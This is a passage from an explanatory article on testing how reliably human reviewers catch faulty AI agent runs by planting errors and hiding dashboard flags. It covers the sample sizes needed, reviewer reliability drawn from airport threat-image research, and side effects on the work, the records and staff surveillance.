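n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and m is their average, 0.525. This gives about 173 independent faulty items before and another 173 after. If the company wants to show that the fall was 15 points larger in the dashboard group than in the comparison group, it needs roughly twice as many in each group and period, because the answer then depends on four uncertain hit rates instead of two.

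A single reviewer could not easily judge 173 planted errors with the aids hidden. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 runs a month, with the aids hidden on 100 of them. If 2% of the hidden runs contain planted errors, the reviewer sees two a month and needs more than seven years to reach 173. If 20% contain them, it takes about nine months, but the hidden runs no longer resemble an ordinary queue.

The obvious solution is to pool reviewers. Twenty people who each judge nine planted errors make 180 judgements between them. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so 180 of them contain less information than 180 independent ones. When comparing two groups of reviewers, a common correction is to multiply the number of items by

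1 + (items per reviewer − 1) × correlation

If each reviewer judges nine items and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8. The company would then need about 311 judgements, or 35 reviewers, in each group. The correction is different if the company compares the same people before and after, because stable differences between them cancel out. The uncertainty then depends on how much the change varies between reviewers.

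The planted errors can cause a similar problem, because if all 35 reviewers see the same nine, the result depends heavily on those nine, however many people take part. It is better to draw different errors for each person from a large collection and use a statistical model that allows for differences among reviewers and among errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends that airports pool data, use a large and representative image library, and allow for each item's difficulty.

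The test also needs enough sound runs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10 of 200 sound runs, the 95% interval is about 3% to 9%. For any given hit rate, d′ is about 0.6 higher at the low end of that range than at the high end.

Ranking individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. They found that the Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicted how reliability grew with more false threats:

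new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Here k is how many times longer the test becomes. In the first half-year, 93 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups or for a first impression. Doubling that number would raise the reliability to about 0.82. Decisions that affect someone's job should ideally rest on a reliability above 0.9, and reaching 0.9 took 357 false threats in the first half-year and 728 in the last. The number rose because most screeners were by then scoring close to the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and the same rule would make sense for planted agent errors.

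### Side effects on the work

Planted errors make faults more common in the queue that reviewers work on. If 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty and the company adds 20 planted faults, the share of faulty runs rises from 2% to 3.9%. Reviewers may then catch more of the real faults, but they may get worse again if the company stops planting errors. To avoid mistaking this effect for a change in skill, the company should keep the share of planted errors constant over time and equal in both groups.

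Frequent planted errors can also create a false sense of security. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners only ever meet threats through TIP, they may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no threat was planted in it. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a suspicious payment and learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that rejecting it was a mistake. Training should make clear that a suspicious run is more urgent when it isn't a test, because the money is real.

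Hiding the aids can do more direct harm, since reviewers may miss real faults that a flag would have revealed. In the opening example, the reviewer caught 90% of faulty runs with flags and 40% without. If the company hides the flags on 100 of 1,000 runs, and two of those 100 are faulty, it should expect about one extra missed fault.

The company can avoid most of this drawback by having reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the flags and letting them change it afterwards. For live approvals, the agent would have to wait for the final verdict. Reviewers may put less effort into a first verdict if they know they will see the flags later, so the company should still hold formal tests in which they can't change their verdict. Seeing the flags afterwards also gives reviewers practice with feedback, which probably helps their skill but makes the hidden items training as well as a measurement.

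The company must also keep planted errors out of its real records. A false overcharge shouldn't reach the supplier, and a developer shouldn't spend a morning investigating it. Airports remove the false threat and have the screener examine the bag again, in case it also contains a real one. A dashboard could likewise restore the original run after each planted error and have the reviewer decide again.

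A planted error only works if the reviewer doesn't know which item it is, so the test involves some deception. Airports limit the deception by telling screeners the system exists. The screeners in Buser's study knew TIP was monitoring their performance, yet their scores still predicted covert-test results. An employer could likewise explain beforehand why it plants errors, roughly how often, and who will see the results. Knowing about the test may make reviewers more careful, but that effect matters less if both groups know.

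Staff probably care more about how their employer uses the scores. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed plant could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also raise the risk of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it. Reviewers who could lose a bonus over missed plants would have good reason to learn what plants look like, tell their colleagues, and reject anything similar.

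Giving a reviewer a break after one missed planted error does little harm, even if the miss was bad luck. Retraining or a penalty should require far more evidence, because streaks of misses can also happen by chance. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of planted errors has about a one in ten chance of missing at least three in a row in any set of four, and would do so fairly often over a year.
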